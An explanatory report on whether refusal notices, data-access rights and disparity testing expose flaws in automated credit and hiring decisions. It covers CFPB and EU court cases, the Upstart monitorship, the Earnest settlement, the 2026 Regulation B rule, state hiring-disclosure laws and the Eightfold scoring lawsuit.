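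In the most serious case, Citibank gave applicants for store credit cards false reasons for refusing them. In November 2023 the CFPB ordered the bank to pay $24.5 million in penalties and $1.4 million to applicants. The CFPB found that from at least 2015 to 2021, employees had singled out people whose surnames suggested Armenian descent, often because they ended in "-ian" or "-yan", and had refused some of them on suspicion of fraud. Supervisors told employees not to discuss this in writing or on recorded phone lines. The order addressed discrimination by staff, so there was no model to retrain. Massachusetts also alleged defective notices in its 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest, along with complaints about the lender's outcomes.

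Applicants can also sue under ECOA. A court can award an individual actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and it can order a lender to change its conduct. In *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004), a car dealer had decided not to send a customer's application to any lender and had not notified her. A federal appeals court held that this could count as an adverse action that the dealer had to explain to her. The ruling extended the duty to dealers who had been turning applicants away without notice, but it did not address whether they were turning away the right ones.

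According to its *Annual Performance Report FY25*, the CFPB has since made checks on adverse action notices part of its work on "debanking", the practice of closing or refusing accounts on grounds such as a customer's politics or religion. A notice that gives the honest reason could well reveal this kind of decision, because a bank that closes an account over a customer's politics is following a rule that one sentence can describe, unlike a lender that trained its model on the wrong outcome.

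### European rights to the logic of a score

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

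"The logic involved" could cover more than a list of principal reasons. European data protection authorities issued guidelines in 2018 that recommend telling people how a profile is built, including any statistics used in the analysis, and why the profile is relevant to the decision. A lender that took the last recommendation seriously would have to say why the outcome it predicts is a good basis for refusing credit. But the guidelines are not binding, and the main court cases have been about who must explain and how much.

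The *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21) began when a lender refused a German woman a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked what data SCHUFA held and wanted it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, an applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and the bureau had no duty to disclose it.

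*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have altered the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

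That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, which holds the scoring rule fixed and varies only the facts about the applicant. She could therefore receive a perfect explanation from a model that predicts the wrong thing.

Two German regulators have fined companies over unexplained refusals of credit cards. On 31 May 2023 the Berlin data protection commissioner announced a €300,000 fine against a bank whose algorithm had rejected a customer with a good SCHUFA score and a regular high income. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring and would not tell him why it thought he was a poor risk. Without the reason, he could not properly contest the decision. The bank accepted the fine, had already changed some of its processes, and promised further improvements.

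On 30 September 2025 the Hamburg commissioner announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company that had automatically rejected several customers despite their good credit standing. When the customers asked for reasons, the company did not answer adequately. The company accepted the fine, which the commissioner had reduced because it cooperated and improved its procedures.

These customers had good credit standing, which suggests that some of the refusals may have been mistakes, perhaps because of wrong data or a badly chosen objective. The commissioners' announcements do not establish whether or why such mistakes occurred. The commissioners penalised the companies for failing to explain the refusals, and the improvements they reported concerned how the companies handle automated decisions and requests for information. Neither announcement described a new label, a new cut-off or a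 test of how many other good customers the algorithm had rejected.

In 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score made up of twelve criteria, with a scale from 100 to 999 points, which consumers can calculate for themselves. This is a change to the model itself, and the closest thing in the European record to the interpretable models that Rudin recommends. The court's ruling may have contributed, but SCHUFA had already begun a broader transparency campaign, so it's hard to know how much. The new score's objective is still to predict whether people will meet their payment obligations. Applicants can now check SCHUFA's arithmetic, but the UK experiment by Belton and colleagues suggests that this may not help them question the rule.

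European law is still changing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Under a revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, people whom a lender assesses automatically have a right to a clear explanation of the assessment and to a human review. The directive also requires lenders to assess creditworthiness in the interest of the consumer, to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt. Applicants and regulators can judge a lender's target against that stated purpose. For example, a model that predicts profit could favour borrowers who pay a lot in late fees, and a lender would struggle to describe that as being in the borrowers' interest. The rules are too new to have produced any cases.

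### How good is the best case for the duty?

Congress wanted credit refusal notices to discourage discrimination, teach people about credit and let them correct mistakes. Defenders of explanation requirements can therefore point out that nobody designed them to correct a model's objective.

The case for explaining refusals is strongest when the data are wrong. In a 2012 FTC study, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with expert help. About 26% found at least one error that could have affected their score, and 21% got a report changed after disputing it. The score changed for 13%, and about 5% moved into a better risk category. Errors are common enough that it is worth telling people when a report has counted against them. Belton and colleagues found that most people will also challenge a refusal based on a false debt if the explanation shows them the debt. But the FTC recruited people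 to look for errors and helped them find them. There seems to be no published count of refusals that lenders reversed because of a notice, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

A US notice may also be too brief for the purpose. If the stated reason is "delinquent credit obligations", the applicant must get her credit report to find out which debt the lender meant. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan and give them a way to correct it, according to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. Belton and colleagues' results suggest that showing people all the data may help a little with bad rules as well as bad records.

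The evidence for deterrence is much weaker. US courts have reasoned that having to explain their decisions will discourage lenders from discriminating. This is plausible, but successes would be nearly impossible to detect, since nobody records the variables that a lender decided not to use. The known cases are discouraging. Citibank's staff were required for years to give true reasons, and they responded by inventing false ones. In 2008 the FTC alleged that the credit card company CompuCredit had cut customers' credit limits for using their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs, without telling them beforehand that it would. CompuCredit settled for an estimated $114 million in credits to customers. The case shows that a lender was willing to use factors it would have been embarrassed to advertise, though it doesn't show that adverse action notices failed, because the FTC brought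 it over deceptive marketing.

Deterrence also affects which variables a lender uses more than the objective its model is trained on. A lender that would be ashamed to write "shops at pawn shops" in a refusal letter can delete that variable and retrain the model on the same label. Other variables can then supply much of the missing information, as Gillis's simulation showed for race, so the lender's decisions might hardly change.

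Notices can also help people prove a case. An applicant who shows that the stated reason was false has evidence that the lender was hiding the real one. A missing notice is itself a violation, which is easier to prove than discrimination. This help may matter more now that the CFPB has narrowed its own fair lending work to cases with direct evidence of intentional racial discrimination, as stated in the *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 2024*. A false reason could lead an investigator to such evidence, though it would not be direct evidence itself.

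When a lender's objective is misspecified, however, the stated reason may be completely true. The applicant with 143 points did have a short residence and a high balance. To show that the lender was predicting the wrong outcome, she would need to know what it predicted and how people like her fared when other lenders accepted them, and her letter contains neither.

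## Did testing lenders' outcomes do better?

A refused applicant can't tell from her letter how the lender treats other people like her. A disparity test partly shows this by comparing approvals or prices across all applicants. From 1977 until July 2026, Regulation B recognised that a lender could discriminate unlawfully through the effects of a neutral policy, and lenders and federal examiners tested credit models on that basis. The tester checks whether the model puts a protected group at a substantial disadvantage and whether it serves a legitimate business need. If it does both, the tester looks for a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the same need.

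### Estimating race and measuring the gap

Mortgage lenders record their applicants' race, but most other lenders don't, so the tester has to estimate it. The law firm Relman Colfax, which spent three years monitoring the lending platform Upstart, used a common method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It combines what is known about people with the applicant's surname and about people in the applicant's neighbourhood:

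P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / Σ,

where Σ is the sum of the same product over all races. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and that Black Americans are six times as likely as white Americans to live in the applicant's area. The products are in the ratio 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 6, or 0.6 to 2.4, so the applicant has an 80% chance of being Black. The test then counts this person as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. Relman Colfax did not test outcomes for Native American or multiracial applicants, because the estimates for them are too unreliable.

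The tester calculates an impact ratio for approvals. The usual measure for interest rates is the difference between two groups' average rates divided by the standard deviation across all applicants. If Black borrowers pay 21% on average, white borrowers pay 20%, and the standard deviation is 5 points, the result is 0.2. Relman Colfax looked for alternatives if the impact ratio was below 0.90 or the interest-rate measure was above 0.30, provided chance was an unlikely explanation. It set a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule because a lender can rebuild a model and predict the effects more easily than an employer can replace a hiring test.

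The tester needs to look at both approvals and loan prices. A bank with a low cap on interest rates will refuse more applicants, so a model's bias will appear mainly in approvals. At a bank with a high cap, the same bias may appear in prices.

### Two models that predict almost equally well

Suppose 1,000 white people and 500 Black people apply for a loan, and 800 of the white applicants and 350 of the Black applicants would repay it. A lender compares its current model with an alternative.

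| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 700 | 660 |
| Black applicants approved | 250 | 308 |
| Impact ratio | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Approved applicants who would default | 60 | 70 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 260 | 252 |
| Correct decisions | 78.7% | 78.5% |
| Cost if a bad loan costs 5 and a lost customer 1 | 560 | 602 |

The models are almost equally accurate, but the current one fails the four-fifths rule and the alternative passes even the 0.90 threshold. Pairs like this can exist because lenders hold many overlapping facts about each applicant. Different combinations of those facts may predict default about equally well overall while ranking individual applicants differently.

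Whether the alternative serves the lender's need as well depends on the measure. The two have almost the same share of correct decisions, but the alternative is 7.5% worse on cost, and the lender could reasonably object to that. Under the old official commentary on Regulation B, the test was whether the need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with less disparate impact, but according to Relman Colfax, neither regulators nor courts set a numerical threshold.

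Relman Colfax's team looked for alternatives by retraining the model many times with different variables and technical settings. An alternative can help one group and hurt another. In the firm's hypothetical example, a model raises the impact ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. The firm might accept that model because the ratio for women stays well above 0.90.

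### What examiners found at card and car lenders

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) reports that examiners tested credit card lenders' scoring models, including some built with machine learning, and found worse approval and pricing outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants. Their analysis suggested that how the lenders had built or used the models caused part of the gap.

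The examiners then searched for alternatives themselves, using free software and keeping each lender's algorithm and credit strategy. For most of the models reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to narrow the gap meaningfully and predict about as well. The lenders had not searched adequately for such alternatives. The examiners had found a fault in the models and a plausible way to fix it, and none of the cases about refusal letters produced anything comparable.

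But the CFPB gave no figures for the gaps or the accuracy. It also writes "institutions" in the plural even when a finding concerns only one, so outsiders can't tell how many lenders it examined. It ordered the lenders to test their models, search for alternatives and document the business need each model serves. By January 2025 the lenders had begun to develop search procedures, but the CFPB did not report that any had replaced a model.

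Examiners found models with more than 1,000 inputs at car lenders. The lenders had kept any input that seemed to add accuracy, without measuring how much it added. They lacked a clear business reason for some of the inputs they had identified as the best predictors of race or other protected traits. Examiners told the lenders to review inputs before using them and to look for less discriminatory models.

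### Upstart and the price of a smaller gap

Banks lend using predictions from Upstart's model, which combines credit records with other facts, including applicants' education. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) recounts how the monitoring began. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that otherwise similar applicants paid more if they had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings, but it began grouping colleges by graduates' incomes instead of average admission test scores. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges with overwhelmingly minority enrolment had the same average as the rest. Later that year, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

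The monitor found no evidence that any single variable was a close stand-in for race, but the approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in all three quarters it reported. The model would have passed a check of each input separately, which is a practical example of the weakness Gillis saw in input tests.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes two alternatives. It reports the errors on Upstart's own scale, which is confidential.

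| Compared with the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, and at least 0.90 |
| Increase in average error, in points | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Change in number of applicants accepting loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Either alternative would have raised Upstart's fee income, because it earns a fee on each loan, but would have lowered its partners' expected profits. The profit estimates assume that the current model's predictions are exactly right, which the monitor knew to be false. Model 4 would also have missed more of the people who default but wrongly flagged fewer of those who repay.

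Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was complete. The monitor instead recommended the method for future models, which led to a dispute over how much extra error Upstart should have to accept.

To measure a model's error, Upstart splits its data into equal parts, trains the model on all but one, and tests it on the part left out. It repeats this for each part and averages the results. Relman Colfax calculated that, with different data, the average would fall within 10 points of the original average about 68% of the time. It argued that any alternative model within those 10 points should be good enough, because Upstart was already willing to use a model whose performance might vary by that much.

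Upstart preferred to compare the two models on the same data. Suppose the current model's errors on three parts of the data are 980, 1,000 and 1,020, and the alternative's are 5 points higher on each part. Upstart's method would detect this difference, but the monitor's would class the two models as equivalent because 5 points is small next to the variation between parts.

Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate, but it doesn't determine whether a small loss of accuracy matters. The monitor's best evidence was on that question. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse than the original on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on loans made in early 2019. The monitor had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's variables, so this result is suggestive at most.

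Model 2 was also about as good as the current model at identifying people who would default. Upstart's error measure includes early repayment too, which costs investors interest. Model 2's lower accuracy may therefore partly reflect worse predictions of early repayment.

By March 2024 Upstart had adopted nearly all the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, and had improved the testing it does before every model update. But it rejected the accuracy standard, and the monitoring ended without agreement. Relman Colfax warns that lenders will rarely adopt an alternative if it has to match the original exactly, because developers tuned the original to do well on the measure used to compare them. Upstart maintains that its stricter approach can still narrow gaps substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. The public reports describe new procedures at Upstart but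 don't show that it started using a model with a smaller gap.

### The Apple Card and the choice of comparison

Relman Colfax compared all applicants without adjusting for their credit records, because how a lender uses those records may cause the gap. New York's inquiry into the Apple Card took a different approach. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained publicly that his credit limit on the card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. The state's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the card's issuer, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants.

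The department reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Women and men with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results. But it criticised the companies' transparency and customer service, because customers had struggled to learn the reasons for their credit limits. Better explanations might have reduced the anger at the bank, but they would not have changed anyone's limit.

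The finding on discrimination depends on comparing people with similar credit records. A wife may have a thin record because the couple's accounts are in her husband's name, and a model may then underestimate how reliably she would repay. If the test compares her only with men whose records are equally thin, it won't detect the problem. Comparing all women with all men might reveal a gap, but it wouldn't show whether the bank had misjudged the risk. That would require checking whether women repaid more often than the model predicted.

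### Earnest: three faults and a copied decision

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with Massachusetts. The *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office sets out the state's allegations, which Earnest denies.

Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. An applicant with a perfect record could therefore lose points because other students had defaulted. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms. Establishing such an effect requires comparing outcomes between groups, but the settlement does not give the size of the gap or describe the test. Earnest had stopped using the variable in September 2017, nearly eight years before the settlement, so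 the settlement could only stop Earnest from using it again.

Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder, before considering whether they could repay. The state alleged that this created a risk of discrimination by national origin. Anyone with access to Earnest's rules could have found this fault by reading them, without statistics.

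The third fault was in the refusal letters. Employees chose reasons from a menu that at times omitted education factors the model used, including the college default rate. If the true reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a program to generate reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the model had refused the applicant without being able to see how it had reached the decision. Investigators could find the menu's omissions by comparing it with the model's inputs.

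The defective letters may have helped conceal the college variable. An applicant who learned that her college's default rate had counted against her might well have objected, since that rate described other people. An accurate notice could have exposed this particular fault, which supports the duty to explain.

A fourth allegation comes closest to a misspecified objective. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Until 2018, underwriters could override the refinancing model, for example to offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, and Earnest had no written policy on how to balance the many factors they considered. A model that copies such decisions has the same fault as the St George's admissions algorithm. Neither a refusal letter nor a gap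 in approval rates would show that a model copied earlier decisions. An investigator would need records of how the lender developed the model, which Selbst and Barocas wanted builders to disclose.

Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models and its automatic refusal rules every year, and again after events such as a model update. It may not use the college default rate or school rank, and it may not bring back the immigration rule. It must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models and that the reasons in its notices are accurate, and it must report to the state. These terms regulate the model itself more closely than any of the orders about notices did. Earnest must also keep each application's predicted risk together with the loan's later repayment history. Performance validation needs these data, but the settlement doesn't expressly require Earnest to compare its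 predictions with repayment, and it doesn't specify what the models should predict.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

By the time of the Earnest settlement, the federal government was abandoning the legal theory behind disparity tests. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". That November, the CFPB proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The rule, published on 22 April 2026, took effect on 21 July.

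The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the statute. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under the housing and employment statutes, where it found language about the effects of an action. The CFPB finds no such language in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. The Federal Reserve had based the old rule on congressional reports from the 1970s, which the CFPB considers insufficient without support in the text. The CFPB also fears that the threat of liability leads lenders to think about race when they set policy and discourages them from trying new methods. It questions whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional but does not decide the issue.

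The worry about race has some basis. In the invented example, a lender that switched to the alternative model would be choosing it for its effects by race, and 40 fewer white applicants would get loans. But the alternative doesn't need to use applicants' race to score them, and it rejects slightly fewer people who would have repaid. The two sides disagree over whether choosing a model for its effects by race amounts to treating people differently by race.

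Opponents rely on the congressional reports. The Senate's 1976 report left courts and agencies free to consider the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact in employment law. Some commenters also argued that the statute's wording is similar to that of other laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims. Many added that the tests matter more as lenders adopt AI. The CFPB replied that policy arguments cannot override the law.

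The January 2025 examination findings cast doubt on an industry commenter's argument that lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers. The card lenders had not found alternatives that examiners could produce with free software. The incentive is also weaker because lenders never see the profit they would have made from good customers they refused.

The rule also restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) contends that the rule practically eliminates them at for-profit companies. Upstart had proposed such a programme during the monitoring as another way to help underserved borrowers, and the rule makes that harder too.

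The courts may not accept the CFPB's reading. LexBlog's *CFPB Finalizes Regulation B Subpart A Rule Largely as Proposed* (2026) predicted that consumer groups would soon sue, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) called it unclear whether judges would agree with the agency. Since 2024, federal courts have had to interpret statutes without deferring to the agencies that enforce them.

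As Financial Services Perspectives (2026) explains, the rule amends Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so it doesn't change state law or the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims. A lender that deliberately uses a neutral factor as a stand-in for race still commits intentional discrimination. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, but for card, car and student lenders, state law is the main remaining basis for disparate-impact cases. Massachusetts reached its settlement with Earnest using its general consumer protection law, without a new AI statute. But some of its allegations also rested on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the one about the college default rate would now be harder to argue.

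### Repayment, profit and the bank's own checks

Even before the federal retreat, disparity tests mostly took the lender's target as given. Upstart's model predicts default and early repayment, and combines these predictions to estimate the cash a loan will bring in. Relman Colfax thought that accurate predictions of both would probably count as a legitimate business need. It acknowledged that some people want to define such needs more narrowly, but it assumed that Upstart could justify its model without examining whether this was true.

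That assumption matters to borrowers. If investors lose interest payments when a loan ends early, a model of cash flow can count against applicants who are likely to repay early. A monitor with a broader mandate could have asked whether those applicants should be charged more, or denied a loan, for that reason. A disparity test would detect the effect only if it differed between groups.

CFPB examiners ordered the card lenders to document their business needs, and that order could have gone a little further. Once a lender writes down "accuracy in predicting default", an examiner can dispute that target. But the examiners' published instructions went no further than measuring alternatives against whatever need the lender had documented.

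Bank supervisors have a separate tradition of validating how well models perform. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. It advised banks to compare predictions with results, keep monitoring models in use, and have people who did not build a model challenge its assumptions. Federal banking agencies revised the guidance in 2026 and kept the advice to compare predictions with results.

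Comparing predicted defaults with actual ones can reveal errors that harm applicants of every race. Relman Colfax made this comparison at Upstart, using loans from 2017 and early 2018. The current model and both alternatives predicted more defaults than occurred, and Model 4 overpredicted the least. When a model overestimates risk, the lender can end up charging creditworthy applicants more or refusing them.

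The guidance aims more narrowly to protect banks from the consequences of bad models. It does not directly cover lenders that aren't banks, and a bank can check its predictions only for applicants it accepted. Validators examine whether a model's design suits its purpose, so they could well object to a label that costs the bank money, such as one that counts any payment 30 days late as a failure. They would have much less reason to object to a label that earns the bank money at its borrowers' expense.

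## What have explanation and disclosure rules achieved in hiring?

Hiring has no general equivalent of the adverse action notice, and in most of the United States an employer can reject an applicant without giving a reason. Since 2020 a few states and the European Union have written disclosure rules for automated screening. Of the four main rules, only the oldest and narrowest was clearly in force by early December 2026, and nobody appears to have paid a penalty under any of them. Better evidence on what disclosure achieves comes from drivers who used European data protection law and from a lawsuit that applies a 1970 statute on credit reports to job applicants' scores.

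### What employers have to disclose

| Rule | Before the decision | After a rejection | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | That AI may analyse the video, how it works and the general characteristics it assesses | No explanation | January 2020 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | That the employer uses an automated tool | The tool's role in the decision; on request, its name and developer and the types and sources of personal data | 1 January 2027 |
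| California privacy rules on automated decisions | How the tool works, what it produces and how to opt out | On request, the tool's purpose, how it processed the person's data and what it produced | 1 January 2027 |
| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | Nothing under this article | On request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably 2 December 2027 |

The Illinois act covers only recorded interviews that software analyses, and it requires the applicant's consent beforehand. It specifies no penalty and does not expressly let applicants sue, and no enforcement action under it seems to have been published. When applicants objected to face scans by HireVue, the best-known vendor, they sued under the state's biometric privacy law, which provides for damages. An advocacy group had also complained to the Federal Trade Commission before HireVue announced in January 2021 that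 it had stopped analysing faces. The company said its own research showed that the images added little to its predictions. Dropping them removed an input but did not change what the software was designed to predict.

Illinois has since added a disparity test. Employers that rely solely on the software to choose whom to interview in person must report the race and ethnicity of the applicants selected and rejected. A state department must then check the reports for signs of bias. Employers can avoid this reporting duty by having a person take part in the choice.

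Colorado moved in the opposite direction. Its 2024 AI act would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess their systems every year, including the measures they used to judge performance. These assessments were the part of the act that most resembled an outcome audit. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties.

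Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires employers to tell a rejected applicant within 30 days what part the tool played. The applicant can have false data corrected, but not "opinions, predictions, scores", and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have enough information to understand the tool's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind its output. Vendors must tell employers which categories of data they used for training. None of these provisions lists the outcome the model learned to predict. Employers may also withhold trade secrets if they tell the applicant they are doing so.

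The attorney general's proposed rules of August 2026 would make the notices more specific. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that employers would have to give the principal reasons for the outcome, and warns that they could no longer use a tool whose vendor can't supply those reasons. A generic reference to "internal policies" would not be enough, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. This standard is close to the one for credit notices and has the same limits.

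Only the attorney general can enforce the Colorado law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, quotes the attorney general's office as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber objects that this promise is not binding and wants a delay of at least a year. A pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could also postpone the law.

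California's rules require more disclosure than Colorado's but cover fewer decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the two in *A view from DC*. California's rules apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement. They do not apply if a recruiter knows how to interpret the score, weighs it with other information and has the authority to decide. Colorado's law covers any score that affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in it. Applicants covered by California's rules can ask for the system's specific purpose. An informative answer would come close to stating the objective, but an employer might well write only that the system ranks applicants by suitability.

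Californian employers must also let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human. They are exempt if they use the tool solely to assess ability to do the job and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This exemption could matter more for misspecified objectives than the disclosures do, because it gives employers that rely on it a reason to check whether high scorers do the job well. Much will depend on what evidence regulators accept. In September 2025, California's privacy agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly for not telling job applicants about their privacy rights, but the case did not involve automated decisions.

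Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions based on high-risk systems, which include software that filters job applications. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which Euronews (2025) reported would cover systems that analyse CVs. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), and the new date for these systems is 2 December 2027, according to Slovenia's communications regulator (AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of the high-risk duties, so a lawyer could argue that its start date did not change. But the right depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, and no case seems to have tested the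 point.

The AI Act also requires vendors to state a system's objective more directly than any of the other laws. Their technical documentation must record "what the system is designed to optimise for", but they prepare it for regulators, and a rejected applicant has no right to read it.

### What drivers learned from Uber and Ola

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola were among the first workers to test the GDPR's right of access in court. The drivers, from Britain and Portugal, sued in Amsterdam with the support of a drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data. Their cases concern the management of people already at work, but the companies' systems raise the same questions as a hiring tool. A lower court mostly sided with the companies in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal mostly sided with the drivers on 4 April 2023.

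In one case, Uber had closed drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud without telling them exactly what they were accused of. Uber said its staff reviewed such cases, but the court found the human involvement in several of the closures little more than symbolic, so it treated them as automated decisions that Uber had to explain. In the other two cases, drivers sought information from Uber and Ola on how they assigned rides, set fares and profiled drivers. Ola, for example, scored each driver's probability of fraud. The court ordered both companies to disclose more and did not accept that trade secrets justified their refusals.

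Disclosure orders did not always produce useful explanations. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber still had not properly explained two of the dismissals, and held it liable for €584,000 in penalties, the largest sum on record in a dispute over explanations at work. The courts did not order either company to change how its software detected fraud or assigned work.

The orders also covered the main criteria behind each decision and their role in it. A driver who knows that location and ratings affect how the company assigns rides still doesn't know whether it is trying to shorten passengers' waits, spread work evenly or increase its own share of the fare, because it could use the same criteria for all three objectives.

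### The suit over Eightfold's scores

Eightfold AI sells software that scores job applicants from 0 to 5 for employers such as Microsoft and PayPal. In January 2026 two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the company in California. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* argues that the scores are consumer reports, like the background checks that the 1970 statute was written to regulate. If so, applicants should have received a separate notice and given their consent before anyone compiled a report. They should also have received a copy of the report and a chance to dispute errors before being rejected.

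Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. She applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and got no interview. She alleges that nobody told her about the report, showed it to her or let her correct it. The complaint also alleges that Eightfold drew on outside sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and that employers often discard low scorers before any person reads their applications. If the plaintiffs win, they could receive federal statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 per violation.

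Eightfold denies that the statute applies. It says it is a software company, not a consumer reporting agency, and that it doesn't compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The plaintiffs had relied partly on 2024 guidance from the CFPB suggesting that companies like Eightfold could be covered, but the agency withdrew that guidance in 2025. The case is now in federal court, and web searches turned up no ruling on Eightfold's motion to dismiss.

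If the plaintiffs won, applicants could find and correct errors in their files, such as a wrong job title, much as credit notices help borrowers do. The score might be harder to obtain, because the statute's general right to see one's file excludes "risk scores or predictors". However, before rejecting someone, an employer would have to give them any report it had used. Correcting the file would not change which outcome Eightfold chose for the score to predict.

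Eightfold AI has publicly described the outcome its hiring software predicts. In the company's *AI-powered talent matching*, an engineer writes that the model learned from tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs, including records of who applied, advanced, was hired and did well. The scoring formula gives high ranks to candidates "likely to engage and succeed at securing the job". Employers can also supply profiles of successful past hires, and the software measures how closely each applicant resembles them. Another component predicts where a person will work next and compares that with the employer doing the hiring. A qualified applicant could therefore lose points because people with similar careers usually go elsewhere.

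Eightfold AI's *Eightfold Matching Model*, a formal disclosure published in connection with New York City's law on hiring tools, describes the model's inputs, the score's scale and the explanations available to employers. It calls the output a "predicted degree of match" but doesn't identify the past outcomes that define a match. The explanations, which are shown to recruiters but not to rejected applicants, break the score down into the relevance of the candidate's skills, work and job titles.

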